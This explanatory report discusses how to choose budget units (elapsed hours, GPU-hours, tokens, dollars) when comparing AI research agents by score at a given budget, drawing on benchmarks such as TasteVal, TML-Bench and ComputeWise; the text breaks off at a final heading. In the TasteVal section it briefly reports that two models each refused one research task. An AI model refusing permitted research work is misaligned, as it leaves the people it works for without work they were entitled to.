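# Choosing the budget unit when AI research agents are compared by score at a given budget

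## What a score-at-budget curve is and what it can be measured in

A score-at-budget curve gives an AI agent's expected score for each amount of a resource it may use, such as hours or dollars. Evaluators draw these curves for research agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, writing code and running experiments to improve a measured result. A typical task is to train a small model to the highest possible accuracy, or to make a training program run faster. These tasks have no natural end point, so an agent with more budget can run more experiments, and its score usually keeps rising for a while. Scores of 60 and 50 for two agents therefore mean little unless the reader knows the budget each agent had, and that budget must be measured in some unit.

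### What happens in a run

A run, or attempt, is one continuous try at a task by one agent. The harness is the software around the language model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text the model has in view) and enforces limits. At each step, the model reads the task and the latest results and writes a command, and the harness executes the command and returns the output. Some commands, such as opening a file, take a moment. Others start a training job on a graphics processor (GPU) that lasts for hours, and the model may have nothing to do until the job ends. A run's resources therefore go into the model's reading and writing, experiments on GPUs, and waiting.

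The share of time an agent spends waiting depends heavily on how long its experiments take. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four agents trained a small language model on 32 GPUs for 104 hours. They were reasoning or running tool calls for about 9% of their session time and waiting on jobs for 87%. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), waiting and grading took 76 to 91% of elapsed time across six runs on a set of competition mathematics problems, though the range on another of its benchmarks was 35 to 95%. By contrast, one round of simulations in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) took only 15 to 30 seconds. The research agent's own analysis and editing took 25.6 of 62.2 hours, or 41%, and was also the largest expense.

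### Four units for a budget

The four common budget units are wall-clock time, GPU-hours, tokens and dollars. Wall-clock time is the time from start to stop, whatever the agent was doing. GPU-hours measure experiment compute, with one GPU-hour being one graphics processor reserved or busy for an hour, depending on which the evaluator counts. Tokens measure the language model's own work. They are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads and writes and that providers charge for. Dollars put GPU time and tokens on one scale by multiplying each by a price.

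The campaign that Zhou and colleagues ran can be measured in every unit: it took 104 elapsed hours and 3,086 GPU-hours, cost about $11,800, and used 29.8 million new input tokens plus 4.5 billion tokens that the model read back from a cache of text it had already processed. The model's own work made up 9% of the dollar cost. No fixed rate converts one unit into another. An agent that read twice as much text while waiting on the same jobs would use the same elapsed hours and GPU-hours but far more tokens. Some benchmarks limit two resources at once. For example, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) stops a run at 40 GPU-hours or 120 elapsed hours, whichever comes first, and does not count the evaluated model's tokens.

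### From a single run to a curve

Suppose that an agent submits several solutions during a run. Let *sᵢ* be the score of submission *i*, and *bᵢ* the amount of the resource that the agent had used by then. The running best at budget *b* is the highest score so far:

*M*(*b*) = max { *sᵢ* : *bᵢ* ≤ *b* }

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) defines the score-at-budget curve as the running best score for a given number of tokens, and the formula works for any unit. The curve never falls. It rises in steps and stays flat while experiments bring no improvement. Before the first submission it has no value, so the evaluator has to supply one, such as the score of the starting code.

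Two runs of the same agent on the same task can reach very different scores, because a language model's output is partly random and early choices constrain later ones. The score-at-budget curve is therefore the expected value of the running best, *S*(*b*) = E[*M*(*b*)]. Evaluators estimate it by averaging the running best over repeated runs and over tasks. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) does this at each point in elapsed time and shows a band of one standard error around the mean.

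The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, because it is partly luck. The agents in *Athanor* measured 23 of their best models again, and for 19 of these the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The mean difference over all 23 was only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, but on a noisier task it could be as large as the gap between two agents. Jaffe and Sherburn pick the best solution so far on one set of data and plot its score on another. This removes most of the bias, and the resulting curve can go down as well as up.

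A budget cap is the most an agent may use of a resource, and spend is what it actually uses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave a web-search agent different caps on its tool calls. It made an average of 13.8 searches per question with a cap of 30, and 14.2 with a cap of 100. Those two results would be far apart on a plot against caps but almost on top of each other on a plot against spend. In *S*(*b*), the budget *b* is the cap, so an agent that stops early keeps its score at every larger cap.

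### One long run, or several runs with different caps

An evaluator who wants *S*(*b*) at many budgets can start one long run and read off the best score so far at each *b*. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) did this with runs of 12 hours or more. Its harness scored a snapshot of the agent's work at fixed intervals and did not show the agent the results. The alternative is to start a separate run for each cap and tell the agent the cap. *TML-Bench* (2026) used caps of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds for data-science problems, because it treats producing a quick baseline and improving a solution step by step as different capabilities. Changing the cap can change the score substantially. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent that writes tasks for another model scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180, because the longer limit left time to try the drafts on that model and adjust their difficulty.

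The two procedures need not produce the same curve. If *M_c*(*b*) is the running best score after using *b* of the budget in a run with cap *c*, then cutting one long run with cap *C* gives E[*M_C*(*b*)], whereas separate caps give E[*M_b*(*b*)]. These are equal if the agent works the same way up to *b* whatever its cap, but it may have good reason not to. An agent with a 24-hour cap may sensibly start with a six-hour training job and have nothing to submit at hour four, whereas with a four-hour cap it would train something smaller. Cutting the 24-hour run at hour four then understates what the agent can do in four hours.

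Computer scientists knew of this problem long before language models. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes interruptible algorithms, which have a solution ready whenever someone stops them, from contract algorithms, which need to know their running time in advance and may have no solution until that time ends. The paper also recounts a worst-case bound for using a contract algorithm when the stopping time is unknown. If one runs the algorithm for 1, 2, 4, 8 units of time and so on, then at any moment *t* after the first unit, the longest finished run has lasted at least *t*/4, and no schedule on one processor can guarantee a larger fraction. Separate runs also take the evaluator more time, since caps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours require up to 15 hours of running, compared with 8 for one long run.

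It is unclear how much an agent gains in practice from knowing its cap. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a running display of the remaining tool calls raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 12.6 to 14.6%. Without the display, agents tended to stop early. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain in program repair. Under the same cap, the agent fixed the program in 57.9% of runs when the prompt stated the cap and in 60.7% when the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length, a difference within the margin of error. But that cap allowed only about two attempts at a fix, which left the agent little to plan. Knowing the cap is probably more useful to a research agent that must decide how long to train a model.

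A curve can also extend past the end of a single run. With best-of-*k*, the evaluator runs *k* independent attempts at the same task and keeps the highest score. If each attempt uses *b*, that score is plotted at *kb* in any unit that adds up across attempts, such as tokens. In wall-clock time, attempts run in parallel take only as long as the longest one.

### Reading a pair of curves

In this invented example, agents A and B attempt a task scored from 0 to 100. Their budget is measured in hours, but any unit would work.

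| Budget (hours) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 30 | 40 | 46 | 50 | 52 |
| Score of B | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 |

A is ahead up to four hours and B from eight hours on, so the curves cross somewhere between four and eight hours. A fixed-budget reading compares the scores the agents reach at the same budget. At two hours A leads by 40 to 20, and at eight hours B leads by 60 to 50. A single-point comparison reports only one such pair of scores, so its winner here depends on the cap the evaluator chose. A fixed-score reading compares the budgets the agents need to reach the same score. For a score of 40, A needs two hours and B needs four.

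*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes the same two readings for optimisation algorithms, as vertical and horizontal cuts through a plot with budget on the x-axis. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) adds the whole curve as a third view, and the choice among the three depends on the application. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* likewise plots a curve of score against tokens instead of reporting a single score.

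"Twice the score" and "half the budget" are different claims, even about the same two agents. A reaches 40 in two hours and B takes four, but by four hours A has scored 46, a lead of only 15%. Jaffe and Sherburn illustrate their measures with a model that matches a human expert's final score in half the GPU-hours and ends with 1.5 times that score. More generally, suppose one agent does as well at every budget *b* as B does at 2*b*. The gap between their scores at budget *b* is then *S*_B(2*b*) − *S*_B(*b*), which is what B gains by doubling its budget. In the table, that gap is 20 points at two hours and 10 points at eight. Once B's curve has levelled off, the gap is close to zero, although the other agent is still twice as efficient.

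The ratio of scores also depends on where the scale begins. If the starting code scores 10 and the evaluator counts only the points above it, A's lead at two hours becomes 30 to 10, three times B's score instead of twice, but the times of two and four hours don't change. Hansen and colleagues prefer the fixed-score reading for this kind of reason. "Twice as fast" has a meaning on any problem, but nobody can say in general how much harder it is to reach a value twice as good. In packing 26 circles into a square, a case Liu, Mang and colleagues mention, raising the sum of the radii from 1 to 2 is trivial, while the step from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record.

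A fixed-score reading may not give a number for both agents, whereas a fixed-budget reading always does. In the table, B needs eight hours to reach a score of 60, but A has not reached it after sixteen. The evaluator can report only that A needs more than sixteen hours, if it ever gets there. A ratio of budgets also holds only in the unit used to measure it, since half the hours may not be half the GPU-hours, tokens or dollars.

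## Wall-clock hours: what the clock counts

Wall-clock time is the easiest budget to measure, because the evaluator only has to note when a run started and stopped. But the agent controls only part of the elapsed time. An agent may have a low score after eight hours because it chose poor experiments, because its provider ran the model slowly, or because other people's jobs were ahead of its own on a shared cluster.

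### The parts of elapsed time

Elapsed time has five main parts:

*T* = *T*_generate + *T*_experiment + *T*_queue + *T*_limit + *T*_idle

*T*_generate is the time the language model takes to read its context and write tokens. *T*_experiment is the time that training jobs and other commands take to run, and *T*_queue is the time that jobs wait for a free machine. Providers limit how many tokens a customer may use per minute, and *T*_limit is the time an agent loses after reaching that limit. *T*_idle is the remaining time, for example when a job has finished but the agent has not noticed.

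The sum is correct only if each moment is counted once. An agent that edits code while a training job runs is generating and experimenting at the same time, so the evaluator needs a rule for the overlap, such as always counting it as generation.

Responsibility for each part is divided:

| Part | What the agent decides | What others decide |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | How much to read and write | The provider sets the tokens per second |
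| Experiments | Which experiments to run, and how large | The cluster's owner supplies the hardware |
| Queueing | When to submit a job and how many GPUs to request | The scheduler and other users set the wait |
| Rate limits | How quickly to use tokens | The provider sets the limit |
| Idling | Whether to check on jobs | The harness's designer chooses how the agent learns that a job has ended |

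Generation alone can take a long time. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements of Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.2 by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The model averaged 45 minutes per task and took more than four minutes to produce its first token. At that pace, a run capped at 240 seconds would end before the model issued its first command.

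### Queueing and training in a ten-week project

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent design an image-recognition network on a shared cluster. Over about ten weeks, it submitted around 150 training jobs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Queueing and training took roughly 90% of the elapsed time, and the agent's activity took the rest.

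In a typical cycle, the agent searched the literature for a few seconds, edited code for less than a minute, submitted a job and ended its turn. The job waited in the queue, often for longer than any other step took, and then trained for minutes to days. When it finished, a script prompted the agent to continue, and the agent read and recorded the result in seconds.

Safdar and Saadeldin do not divide the 90% between queueing and training, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The cluster allowed each user at most two GPUs, so 2,400 GPU-hours took at least 1,200 of the 1,680 hours in ten weeks. Training therefore took at least 71% of the time, leaving at most about 19% for queueing. Queueing could still be the longest step in many cycles, because half the substantive training runs took less than about two and a half hours, while the longest took six days.

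The 10% for the agent's activity is harder to explain. It comes to 168 hours, but 150 cycles with under two minutes of agent work each take less than five hours. Debugging and stalls may account for some of the difference. Long sessions occasionally reached the provider's rate limit, and early in the project the agent sometimes stopped after submitting a job and did not return to read the result. An evaluator can separate these causes only by recording when each one starts and ends.

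Much of the waiting also came from the researchers' decision to allow only one experiment at a time. They accepted a longer project so that each change in the score would have one clear cause. With more GPUs and several jobs at once, the same agent could have run the same experiments in fewer weeks. The ten weeks therefore depend on the cluster and the workflow as well as on the agent.

### The case for hours

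Despite these problems, hours have advantages. A time cap is easy to enforce, since the harness can stop a run without access to token counts or bills. The logs of *TML-Bench* contain no token counts, so its agents could not have been compared by tokens afterwards, but its time caps worked. Hours also make it easier to compare agents with people, because an evaluator can give a human expert and an agent the same working day, whereas a token cap can't be applied to the human.

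For some questions, elapsed time is what matters. A team that wants a faster training program by Friday needs to know when an agent will deliver it, and three hours in a queue delay the result as much as three hours of slow generation. Elapsed time also matters to anyone asking how much agents could speed up AI research as a whole. If experiments take 90% of the time, a model that thinks twice as fast but runs the same experiments shortens the work by only 5%, and a clock that left out the waiting would hide how small that gain is.

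### What changed with the cap in TML-Bench

*TML-Bench* gave ten models with openly available weights 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds on each of four prediction contests from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. The timer started with the run and covered everything the agent did: reading the task, training, revising and writing the final file. The time spent checking and scoring that file afterwards did not count.

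If an agent exceeded the cap by more than a small grace period, the harness marked the run as a timeout, even if a submission file already existed. The running best from the previous section would instead keep the score of any solution submitted in time. *TML-Bench* reports the median of the first five successful runs for each model, contest and cap. Timeouts therefore lower a model's separately reported success rate but not its score, so a model that often ran out of time at 240 seconds could still have a good score at that cap.

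More time usually helped, though not reliably. Ten models and four contests give 40 curves, and in 23 of them the median never got worse as the time cap rose. The other 17 got worse at least once, probably in part because five runs are few for agents that vary so much. If the cap had no effect and the three medians came in random order, only about one curve in six, or seven of the 40, would never get worse.

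The gains from more time were sometimes small. In a contest to forecast visitor numbers, the model MiniMax-M2.1 had the lowest error at every time cap. Its error fell from 0.0668 at 240 seconds to 0.0658 at 600 and 0.0655 at 1,200, so five times as much time reduced it by 2%. In a contest to predict which bank customers would leave, MiniMax-M2.1 had the best median score at 240 seconds (0.927) and GPT OSS 120B had the best at 1,200 (0.928), on a scale where 1 is perfect.

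Two features of the design make it hard to attribute these changes to time. First, the instructions changed with the cap. At 1,200 seconds, they focused on XGBoost, a widely used method for this kind of data, so an improvement at that cap could come from the extra ten minutes or from the advice.

The second problem is that the averages across models, which rise with the cap, use rescaled scores. For each contest and cap, *TML-Bench* gives the best model 1 and the worst 0, so the average can rise just because the worst model has fallen further behind. In the visitor contest at 1,200 seconds, the worst model had a median error of 0.108 and the best had 0.065. A model with an error of 0.070 therefore gets about 0.9, but it would get much less if the worst model's error were closer to the best's. The unscaled errors are better evidence of how much extra time helped.

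### Paying for speed

A provider can run the same model faster for customers who pay more. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens at standard speed. In fast mode it costs $16 and $80 and runs up to 2.5 times as fast. The premium was larger when fast mode launched in February 2026 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026) noted that it cost six times the normal price, also for a 2.5-times speed-up.

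Anthropic's developer documentation, *Fast mode*, describes fast mode as the same model in a faster configuration, which produces more output tokens per second but is not meant to shorten the wait for the first one. The model is no more capable in this mode, so any gain in score at a given number of hours comes from fitting more work into that time.

The size of the gain depends on how much of the run is generation. Suppose that generation takes a share *g* of elapsed time and becomes *r* times as fast, while everything else stays the same. A run that took *T* hours now takes

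*T*′ = *T*(1 − *g* + *g*/*r*)

In the campaign by Zhou and colleagues, the agents' reasoning and tool calls together took about 9% of the time. With *r* = 2.5, fast mode would have saved at most 5.4% of the 104 hours, or under six hours. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, where analysis and editing took 41% of 62.2 hours, fast mode could have saved up to 15 hours.

When agents spend most of their time generating tokens, paying for faster generation can change which agent wins. Take the invented agents A and B from the previous section, which scored 46 and 40 after four hours. If B spends five-sixths of its time on generation, generating 2.5 times as fast halves its elapsed time. B then reaches 60 in four hours instead of eight, and beats A by 14 points instead of losing by six. B's decisions are no better than before, and its tokens may have cost twice as much.

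Whether this is unfair to A depends on the question. B's new speed is a real advantage to someone who needs a result soon and can pay for it, but it distorts a comparison meant to show which model is the better researcher. Even without fast mode, comparing two versions of a model in hours can confuse speed with research ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 generates output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. Some of any improvement at a fixed number of hours may come from the faster output alone.

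Evaluators should therefore report the speed at which a model ran, and they may need to log it for every request. According to the *fast mode* user guide for Anthropic's coding tool, the tool drops to standard speed when a customer reaches the fast-mode rate limit and returns to fast mode after a cooldown, so one long run can mix two speeds. Evaluators can log the speed because the developer interface marks each response as "fast" or "standard". The guide also recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, so a benchmark that runs research agents in fast mode may overstate the pace most users will get.

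An agent can also get more done within a time limit by splitting work among subagents, which are additional model instances that each handle part of the task. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of them, or even more than a thousand. A hundred subagents running in parallel for an hour may use a hundred times as many tokens as a single agent. A time cap therefore does not limit spending unless the evaluator also limits how much can run at once.

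### Elapsed, summed and active human hours

"Eight hours" can mean elapsed hours, summed hours or active human hours. Summed hours add up the elapsed hours of several attempts, so three eight-hour attempts run in parallel take eight elapsed hours and 24 summed hours. Active human hours include only the time a person spends working on the task. In the ten-week project, a researcher spent one to two hours a day watching over the agent during active phases. Even if every day was active, that comes to 70 to 140 human hours, compared with 1,680 elapsed hours.

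METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses active human hours to compare two models as assistants. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight active hours to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

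That figure is a rough estimate. METR calls the study a pilot, it covers a single task, and the write-up is a research note that had less review than METR's full research posts. The ratio would also be 2.4 if the Fable 5 group had caught up an hour earlier, and 1.5 if it had caught up an hour later. As a fixed-score reading, it applies to the score that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight hours and could differ at a higher or lower score.

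A model that works well unattended can save its user many active hours without reducing the elapsed time. If a person starts an agent in the evening and returns in the morning, the agent may have worked for twelve hours, none of which count as active human hours. A comparison that budgets active human hours therefore needs a rule for what the agent may do while the person is away.

Active time is also hard to measure when people supervise several agents at once. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, considered their own measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who worked this way. If a developer spends an hour supervising three agents on three tasks, one could count a full hour for each task or twenty minutes for each, a threefold difference in measured human time.

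## GPU-hours: counting the experiments and not the thinking

A budget in GPU-hours can leave out the time a model spends generating text or waiting for a machine, so a slow provider or a crowded cluster need not lower an agent's score. But this also leaves out the model's reasoning, so an agent can do any amount of it without using up the budget. GPU-hours also need a more careful definition than elapsed time, because evaluators count them in different ways and some GPUs do far more work in an hour than others.

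### Reserved hours and busy hours

Reserved GPU-hours are the number of GPUs an agent holds multiplied by the hours it holds them. Busy GPU-hours include only the time when those GPUs are running something.

*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) gave agents four simulated GPUs, which replay recorded training jobs at their original speed. In two runs on the same task, Claude Opus 5.5 ran the same 16 training jobs, about 6.2 GPU-hours of work, and reached the right answer. But one run took 1.7 hours and the other 3.7, so they reserved about 7 and 14.7 GPU-hours. In the slower run, the agent prepared its data with only one processor task per dataset, and all four GPUs sat idle for two hours. Both runs would have finished under a cap of 10 GPU-hours that counted only the time GPUs were busy, but if the cap had counted reserved time, the slower run would have ended without an answer.

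If the evaluator reserves the same GPUs for an entire run, reserved GPU-hours equal elapsed hours multiplied by the number of GPUs. They therefore include every delay from slow generation, and ranking agents by them gives the same order as ranking by elapsed time. Reserved GPU-hours add information beyond elapsed time only if agents release their GPUs between jobs, as they do on many shared clusters, or hold different numbers of GPUs.

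One could defend three GPU-hour totals for the campaign by Zhou and colleagues. The agents had 3,315 GPU-hours available, their jobs held 3,086, and the GPUs showed activity for about 75% of the available time, or roughly 2,490 GPU-hours. The largest total is a third above the smallest. Part of the gap arose inside the jobs, where the GPUs were nearly idle for 155 GPU-hours while a reinforcement-learning step waited for its longest sample to finish, and startup took about 90 GPU-hours.

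A GPU can also count as busy when it is idle most of the time. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of a short sample period, at most a second, during which at least one program was executing on the GPU. According to PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization*, the monitoring tool nvidia-smi reports this figure. If a script uses the GPU for 50 milliseconds of every second and spends the rest loading data, its utilisation is 5%. An evaluator who counts all time with non-zero utilisation records a full GPU-hour for each hour the script runs, while one who averages the utilisation records 0.05 GPU-hours.

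The gap between reserved and busy time varies by task as well as by agent. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), the same model in the same harness kept four GPUs busy most consistently during pre-training, used them in short bursts for reinforcement learning, and barely used its single GPU when building a harness.

Reserved time better measures what an agent costs the hardware's owner, since nobody else can use a GPU that the agent holds. Computing centres charge for reserved time. Users of IT4Innovations, a Czech supercomputing centre, pay for allocated machines whether or not they compute anything, according to its *Resource Accounting Policy*, and NCSA's *Job Accounting* sets out a similar rule for an American centre. Busy time is better for judging an agent's choice of experiments, because it excludes delays unrelated to that choice. But it lets an agent leave expensive hardware idle without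 using any of its budget, and it does not count work on CPUs.

A GPU can also be busy with experiments that the agent didn't need. Pakhomov and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 which of nine training methods to adopt under a given rule. Eight visibly failed the rule within the first half hour, but the agent trained all nine to the end, five times each, along with the baseline. It kept the GPUs busy 93% of the time and used about 71 GPU-hours, though 15.4 would have been enough to answer the question. Across all nine tasks, which the researchers chose because agents wasted time on them, 52% of reserved GPU time went to necessary work and 22% to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the other 26%. High utilisation is therefore weak evidence that a research agent is good. Busy GPU-hours per result are more informative, because an agent that runs pointless experiments uses more GPU-hours to reach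 the same score.

### Hours on different chips

A newer chip usually does more computation in an hour than an older one. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, the GB300 system trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the closely related GB200 at the same scale. The 2,400 GPU-hours that Safdar and Saadeldin report cover several generations of chips, so the total does not show how much computation their agent used.

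One remedy is to convert all chip time to hours on a reference chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* expresses fleets of chips in equivalents of the H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so 40 hours on one would count as about 92 H100-hours.

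Peak rates are only a rough guide to how fast a particular experiment will run. A job that spends most of its time moving data through memory gains little from faster arithmetic. Epoch AI published an index in November 2026 that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, but it covers running models, not training them. Computing centres use cruder conversion factors. Harrison's *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* explains that the Empire AI research consortium charges two units for an hour on its newer GPUs and one for an hour on its older ones, whatever the job. An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving every agent the same chip.

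### Eight GPUs for one hour, or one GPU for eight

Eight GPUs for one hour and one GPU for eight hours both come to eight GPU-hours, but an agent can learn more from the longer run. Suppose that it is looking for the best value of a training setting. Each experiment occupies one GPU for an hour and shows only whether the value it tried was too low or too high. With one GPU, the agent can try the middle of the range, discard half, and repeat. After eight rounds, 1/256 of the range is left. With eight GPUs and one hour, it must choose all eight values in advance. They divide the range into nine parts, and the results leave one of them. In general, *n* GPUs and *r* rounds narrow the range to 1/(*n* + 1)^*r*:

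| GPUs | Rounds of one hour | GPU-hours | Share of the range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 1/25 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1/81 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1/256 |

Computing is serial when experiments run one after another and parallel when they run at the same time. The advantage of serial computing depends on how much each result improves the next experiment. If an agent is only repeating a one-hour training job eight times to measure its noise, running the jobs serially has no advantage, and eight GPUs finish seven hours sooner than one.

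Real agents do not always make good use of extra rounds. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), agents working on a graph-classification task averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. The better of two independent 6-hour attempts, which also take 12 agent-hours, averaged 57.6, so starting a second attempt helped much more than continuing the first. The comparison may even understate the benefit of short runs, because the 6-hour scores come from agents that were planning for 12 hours.

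More parallel hardware doesn't automatically help. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave agents a tool for running several experiments at once. The agents spent their time debugging coordination failures and got worse results than agents that ran experiments in sequence. A total in GPU-hours is therefore hard to interpret without the number of GPUs and the elapsed time.

### A benchmark with a cap of 40 GPU-hours

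*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, sets its budget in serial GPU-hours. It measures what they call "experimental research taste", meaning how well a researcher designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results. Its eight tasks cover areas such as selecting training data, pre-training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. The tasks are secret, but a published example of the same kind asks for the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score is how well a small model trained on that text predicts unseen text.

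The model under test never writes experiment code, so that its taste can be measured separately from its programming skill. It describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, implements it, runs it and reports the outcome. The model reads the report and proposes the next experiment. It sees its score on a validation set, but its final result comes from a hidden test set.

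Each run has one H100 and can run only one experiment at a time. The cap of 40 GPU-hours applies to busy time, when nvidia-smi shows activity, and scoring a submission also counts toward it. The cap of 120 elapsed hours rarely mattered, because the median model run took 48 hours and only 1.3% of runs reached the cap. In practice, the benchmark compares models at equal busy GPU-hours, with no limit on tokens.

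Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per model on each task. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same caps and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline, so each model's average is compared with a higher standard than a typical expert's result.

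### Two multipliers from the same runs

The compute multiplier is a fixed-score reading. Let *s* be the lower of the two final scores, the model's or the expert's. Then

compute multiplier = (GPU-hours the expert needed to reach *s*) / (GPU-hours the model needed to reach *s*)

Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 GPU-hours, and the model first reaches 1 after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, meaning the model needed half as many GPU-hours. If a weaker model finishes at 0.6 after 40 GPU-hours, and the expert reached 0.6 after 10, the weaker model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

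The performance multiplier measures the model's final result at a fixed budget, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's final result scores 1. If the model that reached 1 after 20 hours went on to reach 1.5 by the end, its performance multiplier is 1.5. The extra half point does not affect its compute multiplier, which depends only on how fast it reached 1.

The calculation tends to exaggerate differences because it always counts the run with the lower final score as having needed its whole budget, even if that run stopped improving earlier. If the expert in the example had reached a score of 1 after 30 hours and then made no progress, the multiplier would still be 40/20 = 2 rather than 30/20 = 1.5. This rule is defensible, since the expert had 40 hours and never did better, but a reader could take "half the computing" more literally than the runs support.

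Comparing models directly with the expert also doesn't work for very weak and very strong models. All models that finish below the expert's first submission would get the same multiplier on that task. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0 is nearest to it in time, and multiply the ratios. If a model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 on a task, and Opus 5.0 were 1.3 times as efficient as the expert, the model would get a multiplier of 2.6. They average the results over runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 2 and a 0.5 average to 1.

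These are the results for some of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert per task | 1 | 1 |
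| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval for the compute multiplier lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one task, so their intervals are based on seven. These two intervals overlap heavily, but the errors are correlated across models, so the order of the two models is less uncertain than the overlap suggests.

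The multipliers are fairly robust to changes in the design. When one model, Opus 4.8, did both the research and the coding, its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 in the usual arrangement. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut all runs off at smaller budgets, the ranking barely changed from 10 GPU-hours upwards, and the multiplier of Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. Hiding the scoring method mattered more, and researchers outside benchmarks seldom have a clean score to optimise. On four tasks where models had to guess how their work would be judged, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant.

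### Three months or fifteen

The compute multiplier is now growing much faster than the performance multiplier. For the best models, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 (8.4 to 29.8), with no statistically significant change of pace.

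Both figures come from the same runs, and they are compatible because score curves flatten. Suppose an expert scores 0.7 after 10 GPU-hours and needs 40 to reach 1. An older model that ends at 0.7 has a performance multiplier of 0.7 and a compute multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. A newer model that reaches 1 after 20 GPU-hours and ends at 1.15 has a performance multiplier of 1.15 and a compute multiplier of 40/20 = 2. Its final score is 1.6 times as high as the older model's, but its compute multiplier is eight times as high. If the two models came out nine months apart, the compute multiplier doubled every three months and the performance multiplier about every thirteen. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the real ones for GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5.

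The flattening of the expert's progress may also explain some of the acceleration in December 2025. Early in a run, the expert is improving quickly and needs only a little more compute to reach a much better score, so between o1 and GPT-5 the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold while the compute multiplier rose only 1.7-fold. Once models approach the expert's final score, each small improvement corresponds to many expert hours. Steady growth in final scores could then look like a sudden acceleration in compute efficiency. Alternatively, final scores may have accelerated too, but the data are too noisy to show it. The test for a break in their trend pointed to the same date, but the result was not significant.

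The choice between the two trends affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster one into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI might speed up its own development, the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that a multiplier measured on one GPU, with quick and clean scoring, grows at the same rate in laboratories that run thousands of GPUs in parallel. They think the multiplier for parallel computing probably grows even faster, but their runs provide no evidence on that.

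The models also made this progress with little originality. A language model classified 540 final submissions for the study. Most of the recent ones tuned or combined published methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. If further progress requires new ideas, the three-month doubling may not last.

### More thinking at the same number of GPU-hours

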